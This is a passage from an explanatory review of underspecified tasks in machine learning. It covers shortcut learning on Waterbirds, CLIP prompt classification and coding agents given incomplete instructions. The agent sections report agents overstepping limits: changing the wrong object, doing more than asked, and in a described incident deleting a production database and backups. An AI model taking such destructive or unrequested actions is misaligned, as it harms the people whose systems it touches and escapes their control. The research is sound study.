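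Whether this leakage is a fault depends on what the designer wants. Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that when the list of attributes is incomplete, some leakage may be necessary for a model to be accurate and to respond well to corrections. Saralajew and colleagues accept this, but want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the attributes. This seems reasonable, because a network's unlisted features could be features of the bird, like the unlisted ones birdwatchers use, or could just as well be part of the background, such as a lake.

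### Penalising the wrong region

The second approach needs no names for the attributes. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked for a mask on each image that marks the pixels that should be irrelevant. They then trained the network with the loss

loss = Σₙ −log p(yₙ | xₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₖ(xₙ))² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the last penalizes large parameters θ. In the middle term, A_nd is 1 if a person has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and pₖ is the probability of class k. The derivative is an input gradient, as in the collage experiments, but here it is the gradient of the log-probabilities. Unmarked pixels add nothing to this term.

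Suppose a model has two inputs, bird and water, and its score for "waterbird" is w_bird × bird + w_water × water, which a sigmoid turns into a probability p. The derivative with respect to the water input is w_water × (1 − 2p). If p is 0.99, w_water is 1 and λ₁ is 1,000 (the value in most of the experiments), the penalty is about 960, so training will quickly reduce w_water. Once w_water is down to 0.01, the penalty at the same p is about 0.1. The bird weight can still grow, because nobody marked the bird input.

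The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, while in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training and 55% in the test. With the squares masked, it got about 96% right, as did the same network on digits without squares.

They also made 5 × 5-pixel images that a network could classify by either the corners or the top row. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising reliance on the corners made it use the top row instead, but this required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some images with masks, 50 masks were enough.

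Choosing λ₁ is hard because held-out images from the same source contain the same shortcut, so models trained with a weak penalty score better on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy.

If no masks are available, researchers can apply the method by training one network, then training a second with a penalty on the pixels the first relied on most. On the digits with grey squares, the second network no longer depended on the squares. But someone still has to decide which network to keep, as with the collages.

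### What a gradient can miss

The penalty can miss a region the network relies on, because it measures only how small changes to that region affect the output. Suppose the background contributes tanh(20 × (u − 0.5)) to the score, where u is its blueness, 0.2 for land and 0.8 for water. The contribution is almost exactly −1 for land and +1 for water, but the curve is so flat at both points that its slope is about 0.0005. Even with λ₁ at 1,000, the penalty would be only about 0.0002, although replacing the lake with a lawn would still change the network's answer.

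Ross and colleagues call input gradients first-order explanations, meaning that the gradients describe the model only near a given image. They also note that masks are hard to specify when single inputs have no clear meaning, as is often true of pixels. A mask also can't separate two features in the same place, such as a bird's shape and its colour.

In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider gradient-based explanations only weakly faithful to how a model decides. They instead look for whole regions of an image whose removal pushes the model's answer towards another class. They then fill those regions with blurred or averaged pixels and train the network to still give the original label. A network that recognises a swan only by its head would have to learn the neck and wings too.

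On ImageNet-R, which contains unusual renderings of ImageNet classes, this method raised one model's accuracy by 18 points. It doesn't require anyone to draw masks, but it also has no information about which region the designer considers irrelevant. It encourages the network to use more of the evidence, some of which may be in the background.

### Removing background concepts from Waterbirds

Many recent concept models don't need attribute labels. They use CLIP to score how well an image matches a phrase, so a designer only has to supply phrases such as "duck-like body" or "lake". If the model relies on "lake", an expert can remove that phrase.

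Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, explain why removal alone often fails. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, or the model may have depended on the removed ones so heavily that it can't work without them. Their method, CBDebug, therefore uses the unwanted concepts to guide retraining. It scores every training image for those concepts, and trains a small classifier to tell the real pairs of scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. Each image then gets the weight

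weight = probability that the pair is shuffled / probability that it is real

In shuffled data, the background doesn't predict the label, so unusual combinations of label and background get large weights. If the concept scores identified the backgrounds perfectly, the weights for the standard Waterbirds training set would be about 14.7 for waterbirds on land, 5.2 for landbirds on water, 0.8 for landbirds on land and 0.3 for waterbirds on water. After weighting, 74% of each kind of bird would be on land. CBDebug also alters images that follow the usual pattern, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. Across several datasets and two kinds of concept model, CBDebug improved worst-group accuracy by up to 26%.

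A harder test is to train without any mismatched birds. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, using a list of 533 phrases. They compared a linear model with their own, which uses decision trees to combine the scores. Each model selected a few phrases, and the researchers removed those about the background, such as "harbor", "lake" and "tree".

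| Accuracy | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree model, before | 58.0% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| Background phrases removed | 97.7% | 11.7% | 100.0% | 36.1% |
| Retrained on bird phrases | 68.1% | 41.3% | 98.9% | 82.7% |
| Linear model, before | 61.2% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 88.3% |
| Background phrases removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
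| Retrained on bird phrases | 74.5% | 35.2% | 99.6% | 77.3% |

Without retraining, the tree model called most birds landbirds. After removal, the linear model scored 0% on both mismatched groups and 100% on both matched ones, as a perfect background classifier would. Bénard and colleagues describe it as a trivial predictor with no useful signal left, but a model that always gave the same answer would be right about one kind of bird on both backgrounds. Either the remaining bird phrases were tracking the background or the row of results contains a mistake, so it isn't good evidence about what removal does.

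Retraining raised both models' worst-group accuracy, but only to 41.3% and 35.2%. Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping reached 92.2% when they also trained without mismatched birds, though with a different network. A likely reason for the gap is that CLIP compares each phrase with the whole image, so a lake may raise the score for "duck-like body" even when there is no duck. Deleting "lake" from the list doesn't prevent this.

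### Erasing a concept inside the network

It is also possible to remove a concept from a network's internal representation of an image. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, compare ways of finding a direction v, of length 1, that corresponds to a concept. They then subtract the part of the representation h that lies along it:

new h = h − (v · h) v

Suppose the direction for water is (1, 0), the direction for ducks is (0.6, 0.8), and a duck on a lawn has the representation (3, 4). The evidence for a duck is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Erasing the water direction leaves (0, 4) and reduces the evidence for a duck to 3.2, even though the picture contained no water. Zaigrajew and colleagues call this kind of side effect collateral damage. In their tests, even the method that separated concepts best, a linear support vector machine, didn't avoid it entirely.

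More selective methods look for the internal features that affect a particular decision. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports that removing the spurious ones raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by 23%, compared with 5% when the features were found by a more common method. An earlier method, SpLiCE, needed a person to choose concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest", while the newer one selects them automatically. The comparison doesn't cover landbirds on water.

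Waterbirds may also be getting less useful for such tests. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) left it out of its final evaluation because the three pretrained models it used, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, didn't seem to pick up the background shortcut. The paper doesn't explain why they didn't.

### Who supplies the annotation

| Method | What people supply | Who can do it |
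| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept bottleneck, labels per species | 112 attributes for 200 species (22,400 labels) | someone who knows the species, or many workers voting |
| Concept bottleneck, labels per photograph | 112 attributes for 11,788 photographs (about 1.3 million labels) | anyone who can judge the attributes by eye |
| Gradient penalty | a mask for each annotated image | anyone who can see which region is irrelevant |
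| Removing concepts | a decision to keep or remove each concept | an expert in the subject |
| Erasing a direction | typically 500 images with the concept and 500 without | anyone who can recognise the concept |
| Chen and colleagues' masking | nothing beyond the class labels | – |

Koh and colleagues' species-level labels didn't save any work, because they came from votes on individual photographs. A designer could in principle copy such labels from a field guide, but those labels would also describe the typical bird instead of the one in the picture.

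Removing concepts takes the fewest decisions, and Enouen and Galhotra also got strong results when a language model made those decisions. Labels for medical images usually have to come from specialists. Radiologists graded the findings in the knee X-rays, but they already assess those findings when they grade arthritis, so recording them adds less work than recording a feature that nobody normally writes down.

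## Tasks stated in words: vision-language models and coding agents

Labels, masks and attribute lists are indirect ways of telling a network what to do. A designer can now also write the task as a sentence. Vision-language models sort photographs using the words "landbird" and "waterbird", without labelled examples, and coding agents carry out written instructions on a computer. This works quite well for agents, though only for the parts of the task that are written down, and less well for photographs.

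### Classifying a photograph from a prompt

CLIP, which some of the concept models used to score phrases, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, a vector, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that each image's vector matches the vector of its own caption better than it matches those of other captions. To classify a bird, the designer writes one prompt for each label, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and the program picks the label with the higher score:

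score k = γ × (image vector · text vector k) + b

Every vector has length 1, so the product in brackets is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In CLIP, γ is 100 and b is 0. If the cosine is 0.25 for "waterbird" and 0.24 for "landbird", the scores are 25 and 24, and a softmax gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.73. A very small change in the image vector can therefore change the answer.

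The model doesn't train on Waterbirds in this setup, but the captions it did train on contain the same link between birds and places. People photograph mallards on ponds and often mention the pond in the caption, so recording the water in the image vector helps the network find the right caption. Most pictures captioned with the name of a waterbird also show water, so the text vector for "waterbird" probably points partly towards water too. The designer's prompt names the right class, but the model learned what the words mean from photographs with the usual backgrounds.

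Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured how much of the background ends up in the image vector. They pasted random objects onto random scenes to make 300,000 composites, then compared each composite's vector with the sum of the vectors for the object alone and the scene alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. It was 0.72 for a network of the same design trained on ImageNet labels. A vision-language model's score for "waterbird" is therefore approximately the sum of how well the bird matches the word and how well the background matches it.

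### Waterbirds without any training

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested several frozen models, whose parameters were unchanged after pretraining. They used two sets of prompts. One named the two classes. The other named all 200 species in CUB, and they pooled the species scores into a score for each class.

| Accuracy on the Waterbirds test set | Two class names | 200 species names |
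| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 70.6% | 84.5% |
| CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection | 61.6% | 86.7% |
| SigLIP | 81.4% | 93.8% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, larger version | 83.9% | 95.0% |
| LAION CLIP, larger version | 74.2% | 93.4% |

Landbirds make up 4,510 of the 5,794 test images, so a program that always answered "landbird" would score 77.8%. With the plain prompts, three of the five models score lower than that. Using species names in the prompts raises scores by 11 to 25 points and requires only a list of species sorted into the two classes.

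Here too, overall accuracy hides poor performance on some groups. In Zaazou and Thomas's tests, CLIP averaged 74.5% from prompts alone but got only 51.3% in the worst group, and SigLIP 2 averaged 72.4% but got only 50.9%. Both worst-group scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

To check that the background was responsible, Sahoo and colleagues pasted each test bird onto other scenes. Moving a bird from the wrong kind of background to its usual kind raised accuracy for every model, prompt set and group they compared, and moving it the other way lowered accuracy every time. (They caution that pasting leaves visible traces, so the experiment doesn't isolate the background perfectly.)

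A prompt can still work better than examples. Zaazou and Thomas trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors, using a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched birds. Its worst-group accuracy was 24.5%, less than half of what the prompt achieved. The word "waterbird" at least partly indicates whether the bird or the water matters, which the examples in that dataset leave open.

### Letting the model abstain

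A designer might let the model pass difficult photographs to a person. Sahoo and colleagues tried this by setting a confidence threshold so that the model answered for about 80% of the images. The usual measure of confidence for such a model is the margin, the difference between its two highest scores.

But the margin also depends on the background. Suppose the bird contributes 2 points in favour of the right answer, and the background contributes 1 point for or against it. A duck on a pond then has a margin of 3 and a duck on a lawn has a margin of 1, so a threshold of 2 keeps the first and rejects the second, though the model gets both right. If the bird is hard to make out and contributes only 0.5 points, a background that contributes 3 points against the right answer makes the model confidently wrong, with a margin of 2.5.

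Both effects appeared in the results. With species prompts, the models' answer rate was 13 to 22 percentage points lower in the least-answered group than overall. With plain prompts, the worst group's answers became less reliable as abstention increased. When the LAION model went from answering about 90% of the images to about 70%, its error rate on the images it answered fell from 37.2% to 34.7% overall but rose from 73.0% to 78.6% in the worst group.

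Using the highest score instead of the margin as the measure of confidence shrank the difference in coverage to between 4 and 6 points with species prompts, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings such as grass and water, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For OpenAI's CLIP, it was no better there than mixing random noise into the margin, which also evens out coverage. So a designer could not safely adopt any of the confidence measures in this study without checking it on her own groups.

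### Taking the background out of the vectors

If the image vector is roughly object plus scenery, averaging over many sceneries should leave mostly the object. Zaazou and Thomas use this in a method that retrains the image network in two steps:

- **Anchors.** The program pastes one cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and averages the vectors that the original network gives them. The backgrounds' contributions average out to roughly the same vector for every object, so they no longer help to tell classes apart.
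- **Alignment.** The program pastes the object onto new backgrounds and trains the network to give each composite the object's anchor, with a loss of 1 minus the cosine between the two vectors.

With prompts alone, this retraining raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 51.3% to 72.1%, but SigLIP 2's only from 50.9% to 59.1%. Two earlier methods that also need no labels from the task got CLIP to 58.0% and 59.7%. Adding a classifier trained without mismatched birds brought the retrained networks to 91.8% and 92.7%, about the same as Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping. Training the networks on the same composites with ordinary class labels gave 71.4% and 76.8%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the anchors' benefit.

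The cut-out birds came from CUB, like those in Waterbirds, so a test on ordinary photographs matters. In 2024, Wang and colleagues published CounterAnimal, a dataset of natural photographs of animals in usual and unusual settings, such as polar bears on ice and on grass. Their paper is one of the main reasons researchers accept that CLIP depends on backgrounds even when it works from prompts. On two bird species from CounterAnimal, bramblings and bulbuls, Zaazou and Thomas's method raised SigLIP 2's worst-group accuracy from 36.3% to 56.7% with prompts alone. This is a real improvement, but the accuracy is still too low to rely on.

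Retraining makes the network worse at recognising backgrounds, which matters if someone later wants to search for pictures of lakes. The method also can't remove a cue on the object itself. The need for masks is a smaller problem, since using 50 cut-out objects gave results within three points of using the full set of about 5,000, and even plain boxes around the birds gave 82.5%.

Larger models are much more accurate on average. With species prompts, the larger version of OpenAI's CLIP makes about a third as many mistakes as the smaller one. But under the margin, its coverage gap grew from 13.3 to 31.8 points, while the LAION model's fell from 22.0 to 9.1. SigLIP differs from the two smaller CLIP models in its data, its loss and its finer division of the image, so any of these could explain its higher scores. On this evidence, scale and more varied data make mistakes rarer but don't reliably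 change which birds the models get wrong.

### Sentences that don't contain the answer

The task used to train language models, predicting missing or upcoming words, is also underspecified. McMilin (2024) points out in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* that many words may suit a given gap, but only the word in the original text minimises the loss.

McMilin tested models on sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", where nothing indicates whether the missing word is "he" or "she", but the models' probabilities for the two pronouns changed with the year. A plausible cause is selection bias. If older texts are mostly about men, gender and date are related in the data even though they aren't in the world. The effect was similar across models that varied more than a thousandfold in size, and the method of post-training made more difference than size.

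In Waterbirds, the bird is in the picture and the network could have used it. Here the input doesn't contain the answer, so reading the sentence more carefully wouldn't help. The sensible response would be to point out that the answer is missing. A model that has to fill in a pronoun can't do that, but an agent can because it can write back to the user.

### Leaving things out of an agent's instructions

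An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other programs. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it information and executes its commands. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the written instructions for such a system have gaps.

One study used 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, each written in seven versions. One version gives everything the agent needs. Each of the other six leaves out one kind of information or makes it ambiguous, either the goal (what to produce), the context (which files and sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). For example, the full version of a file-counting task asks for an exact line count. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal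 names the file but not what to produce. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

The researchers scored completion and compliance separately. Completion meant producing the intended result, and compliance meant breaking none of the intended constraints, including any that the agent's instructions didn't mention.

| What the instructions lacked | Completed | Complied | Both |
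| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, gaps in the goal lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points, while gaps in the constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing altogether, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, so the completion rate alone would not have revealed that every run that completed its task broke the constraints.

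Nobody had told the agents behind the 4.7% about the rules, so the figure doesn't show disobedience. It also doesn't estimate how often agents break unwritten rules in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately put forbidden tools within reach. When the instructions included the constraints, agents nearly always kept to them (98.7%, first row). By contrast, the vision-language model that Roder and Schweighofer told to ignore the background still got only 70.6% of the worst group right. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but agents apparently follow an instruction like "don't open the credentials file" much more reliably than an image classifier follows "don't look at the water".

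A model's success rate with full instructions didn't predict its success rate with incomplete ones. Of the five models, the two GPT models had the highest success rates with full instructions and the lowest averages over the six incomplete versions. Repeating a run on the same task also often changed the result. One of the DeepSeek models succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9% of the incomplete tasks, but all three times on only 11.0%.

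### Acting on the wrong object

Some gaps in instructions are more dangerous than others. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks on running software systems, such as deleting old branches of a project or restarting a service. It describes a 2026 incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a company's test system, deleted the company's production database and the backups.

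They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how clearly it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake would do. The agents worked in isolated copies with no human approving their commands. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted at all, depending on the model and harness, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. (Counting the runs in which agents did nothing, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.)

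How precisely the instruction identified the object mattered most. When it identified the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" where several objects would fit, this fell to 8.6%. The stakes made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or production system.

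### Ten programs with the same mistake

Several tools detect unclear requests by having the model answer the same request more than once. If the resulting programs behave differently, the request probably has more than one reading, and the tool can ask the user which one they meant.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three models programming exercises that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and collected ten programs for each. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong in 23% to 55% of the rewritten tasks. This happened in at least 10% of the tasks with the original wording.

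One of the original exercises asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "cat", the natural answer is 7.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return it, with no hint that the task could be read another way. In the exercise's own tests, the correct answer is the largest whole number, 3.

As with D'Amour and colleagues' repeated training runs, agreement is inconclusive, and taking more samples helps only slowly. If k programs all behave the same way, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next one behaves differently is at most ε, where

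k = log 0.05 / log(1 − ε)

For ten programs, ε is 0.26, so a second reading could still turn up a quarter of the time. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 300 programs. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating that many for each of the 378 MBPP exercises would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten each. Even 300 programs would reveal only readings that the model sometimes produces.

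### Test suites as proxies

Coding tasks usually use a test suite instead of labels. The suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Pro, which consists of real problems from software projects, uses some tests that fail before the repair and must pass afterwards, and others that already pass and must continue to. A program that passes all of them counts as correct. Like a loss on a dataset, the test result is a proxy for what the user wanted, so the tests can accept a program that does something else or reject one that does the right thing.

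A test suite can pass code that doesn't do what the user intended if none of its inputs makes the code behave differently from the intended program. Richter and Papadakis repeated part of their study with inputs written by a language model instead of the benchmarks' own. On most of the benchmarks, slightly more tasks appeared to have ten wrong programs that all behaved identically, probably because the generated inputs were worse at telling wrong programs apart. Tests that check only the result also don't show how an agent reached it. Ji and colleagues remark that, by that standard, an agent that force-deletes a protected branch has "done the task".

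A test suite can also reject code that follows the instructions. The test that accepts only 3 is a small example, and larger benchmarks have the same fault. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark. The rate among the rest may well be lower, because the auditors chose problems that were hard for models.

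The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This matters more when a test accepts only one of several reasonable solutions, because a model that has memorized the published solution will pass, while one that works out its own may fail.

Careful scoring of agents doesn't avoid this. Ji and colleagues wrote a separate check for each task, but acknowledge that a check may occasionally fail to credit defensible behavior.

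### Whether the agent can simply ask

Instructions might not need to be complete if a competent agent will ask about whatever is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LHAW* by removing information from tasks in three benchmarks and giving the agents a tool to question a simulated user, who knew the missing information and answered questions about it. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three attempts.

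| Benchmark and model | Attempts with a question | Solved, no questions possible | Solved, questions possible | Solved with the original instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 100% |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% | 88% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% | 96% |
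| SWE-bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% | 87% |

On SWE-bench Pro, several incomplete versions can come from one original task, so the last column isn't an exact ceiling. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of other programs, asking questions recovered more than half of the performance these two models had lost. But some models rarely asked when repairing code, and even those that frequently asked didn't always regain their original performance. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

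Questions also take up the user's time. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When they described a supervisor ready to answer, the model asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions added about 9 points, less than half the gain per question with the executive. Simulated users don't get annoyed or give vague answers, so the trade-off is probably worse with real users.

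The more serious limitation is that agents ask about some gaps and not others. In Ji and colleagues' study, agents asked more often as the description of the object got vaguer, but hardly more often when a mistake would do more damage. High stakes don't suggest a particular question to ask, the way seeing three old branches does.

A missing constraint also gives an agent no reason to ask a question, because the agent can finish the task without it. Huang and colleagues didn't answer their agents' questions, but they estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked with the same system's average result under full instructions. This estimate is generous because it assumes that one question recovers everything the instructions left out. For gaps in the goal, the replacement raised the share of fully successful runs by 15.3 points. For gaps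 in the constraints, it added about 3 points, and compliance was still only 30.1%. When the constraints were missing altogether, the gains were so small that agents could have asked in only about one run in twenty.

The disagreement-based tools do no better when the model has settled on one reading. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1-mini on the ambiguous MBPP exercises. The tool's questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, well short of the 75.8% the model reached with the original wording. In 23% of the tasks, the tool never asked a question because all ten of the model's programs shared the same mistake. When it did ask, it asked about a difference between programs the model had already written, and often the model had misunderstood something else.

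How often an agent asks depends on its harness as well as its model. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% with another. A developer could require approval for every risky command, but people stop reading such requests. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of requests. They suggest that the operating system should refuse the most destructive commands or wait for outside confirmation, whatever the agent has concluded from its instructions, but someone would still have to decide in advance which commands those are.

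## What the intended task is, and whether it can be written down

Designers make a judgement about the task when they decide which commands an agent must never run, or that a bird classifier shouldn't use the water in the background. In the experiments on Waterbirds and chest drains, researchers started from such a judgement and looked for ways to enforce it. Researchers disagree about what justifies these judgements and whether a designer can ever write them down completely.

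Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it isn't causal, meaning that it arises by chance or because a third variable affects both correlated variables. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers rarely use this definition.

### Four standards in 287 papers

Bell and Wang searched an academic database for papers matching "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", and found 713 with at least one citation and a free copy. They screened a random 200, kept the 49 relevant ones, and added 16 that other papers often cited. Both read all 65, noted why each paper treated certain correlations as bad, and compared notes until they agreed on a list of reasons. They then applied the list to the other 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant.

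| Standard | A model should only use correlations that | Papers | Share of 287 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalisability | hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causality | are causal | 12 | 4% |

A paper can count under more than one standard. The shares are approximate because many papers never define "spurious", so the readers had to infer the standard from how each paper justified its work. The search would also have missed papers that use only other terms for the problem, such as "dataset bias".

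One reason for the low share of causal definitions is that testing whether a correlation is causal means changing one thing and seeing whether the other changes, which a researcher can't do with a fixed collection of photographs. The causal standard may also give the wrong answer. Some non-causal correlations are reliable, although *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* describes a version of the standard in which a shortcut's correlation with the label is non-causal "and therefore unreliable" when the process behind the data changes. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night correlates with the range of the tides only because both depend on the moon, yet a model could predict tides from it fairly well. Correlations that are partly causal also seem able to mislead. Being a mallard is part of the reason a bird is on a pond, but the link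 between species and habitat still misleads a classifier when the mallard is on a lawn.

### What each standard leaves unsaid

Generalisability is the easiest of the four to state precisely. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The definition requires that the spurious part adds information about the label y in training and adds none in deployment:

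in training: p(y | core, spurious) ≠ p(y | core)

in deployment: p(y | core, spurious) = p(y | core)

In the earlier Waterbirds calculation, the bird's body indicated the correct class 90% of the time and the background 95%. If both indicate a waterbird, the background raises the probability that it is one from 0.90 to 0.994, so it adds information. In a test set where half of each kind of bird is on each background, the probability stays at 0.90 whatever the background is. The background is therefore spurious for a program used on that test set, but not for one used only on birds in their usual places.

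The strict equality also means that a background matching 60% of the birds in deployment isn't spurious, because it still carries a little information. But a network that learned to rely on the background when it matched 95% of the birds will still follow it in deployment and get the 40% that don't match wrong.

Bell and Wang criticise papers that appeal to generalisability for rarely specifying which new data a rule should generalise to. No rule can hold on every possible dataset, so someone has to choose which ones it should hold on. For example, a cue might still work on photographs from another city but fail on those from another continent.

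Which parts of an image are relevant depends on the list of labels. ImageNet has a class for the tench and one for scuba divers, but none for the anglers who appear in many of the tench photographs. Under ImageNet's labels, only the fish's pixels are relevant in those photographs. If someone added the label "angler", the anglers' hands would be relevant too.

To apply the human-likeness standard, a researcher needs to know how people do the task. Psychologists have mostly studied people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and some findings about visual perception differ substantially in other societies. Designers also sometimes want a program that outperforms people or avoids human biases, and such a program may need to work differently from people.

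### Where the standards disagree

The metal token in Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays fails all four standards. It has nothing to do with the lungs, it won't indicate pneumonia at another hospital, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a missed case could hurt someone. Other cues meet some standards and fail others. Some of the entries below are debatable.

| Cue the model uses | Irrelevant? | Fails on new data? | People wouldn't use it? | Harmful? |
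| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metal token, for pneumonia | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Water, for a waterbird | yes, as the dataset's makers assume | yes, on their test set | no | no |
| Place and date, for a gull | depends on the use | not while ranges stay the same | no | rarely |
| Gender, for blond hair | yes | yes, on blond men | probably | disputed |
| Mention of a minority group, for a toxic comment | debatable | no | debatable | yes |
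| Gender, for a picture of a nurse | debatable | no | no | yes |

Using the place and date of a photograph helps a birdwatcher who wants to name a gull, but hinders one who is studying whether the species is spreading. The photographs are the same in both uses, and so is the correlation of species with place and date.

In the CelebA dataset, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so a network learns to use gender to predict hair colour. Bell and Wang note that researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a protected attribute, although a wrong guess about hair colour is unlikely to do significant harm.

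Toxic comments are a harder case because minority groups receive a disproportionate amount of abuse online, so mentioning one is a true and stable sign that a comment may be abusive. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of comments mentioning gay people are toxic, compared with 10% of all others, and that a particular comment's other wording is equally common in toxic and harmless comments. A calibrated filter scores the comment 0.60 if it mentions gay people and 0.10 if it doesn't. If the filter deletes everything above 0.5, it will delete harmless comments by and about gay people.

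We used the same arithmetic to conclude that the pale gull on the beach was probably a herring gull. The base rate is sound evidence in both cases, but they differ in who the mistakes harm, and that is not recorded in the data.

An image generator that draws only women for "nurse" reflects a stable fact, that most nurses are women, but it also reinforces a stereotype. Someone has to decide whether the goal is to show occupations as they are now or as they could be.

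### The case for features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenge the human-likeness standard more directly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that improves it. Training gives the network no reason to prefer the features people use, such as a tail or a pair of ears, over other equally predictive patterns.

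Ilyas and colleagues draw their evidence from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. They claim that these changes often alter real patterns in the data that predict the label but that people can't see. Earlier researchers tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations.

They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they measure

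usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all allowed small changes δ

Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the label on 90% of images. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a tiny change to any image can flip the feature's sign, its robust usefulness is −1. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust.

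To find out whether such features are enough to learn from, they built a training set in four steps:

- **Choose a wrong class.** For a photograph of a dog, say, the target might be "cat".
- **Change the pixels slightly** until an ordinary trained network classifies the dog as a cat.
- **Label the result "cat"** and put it in the new training set.
- **Train a new network** on these images alone, then test it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

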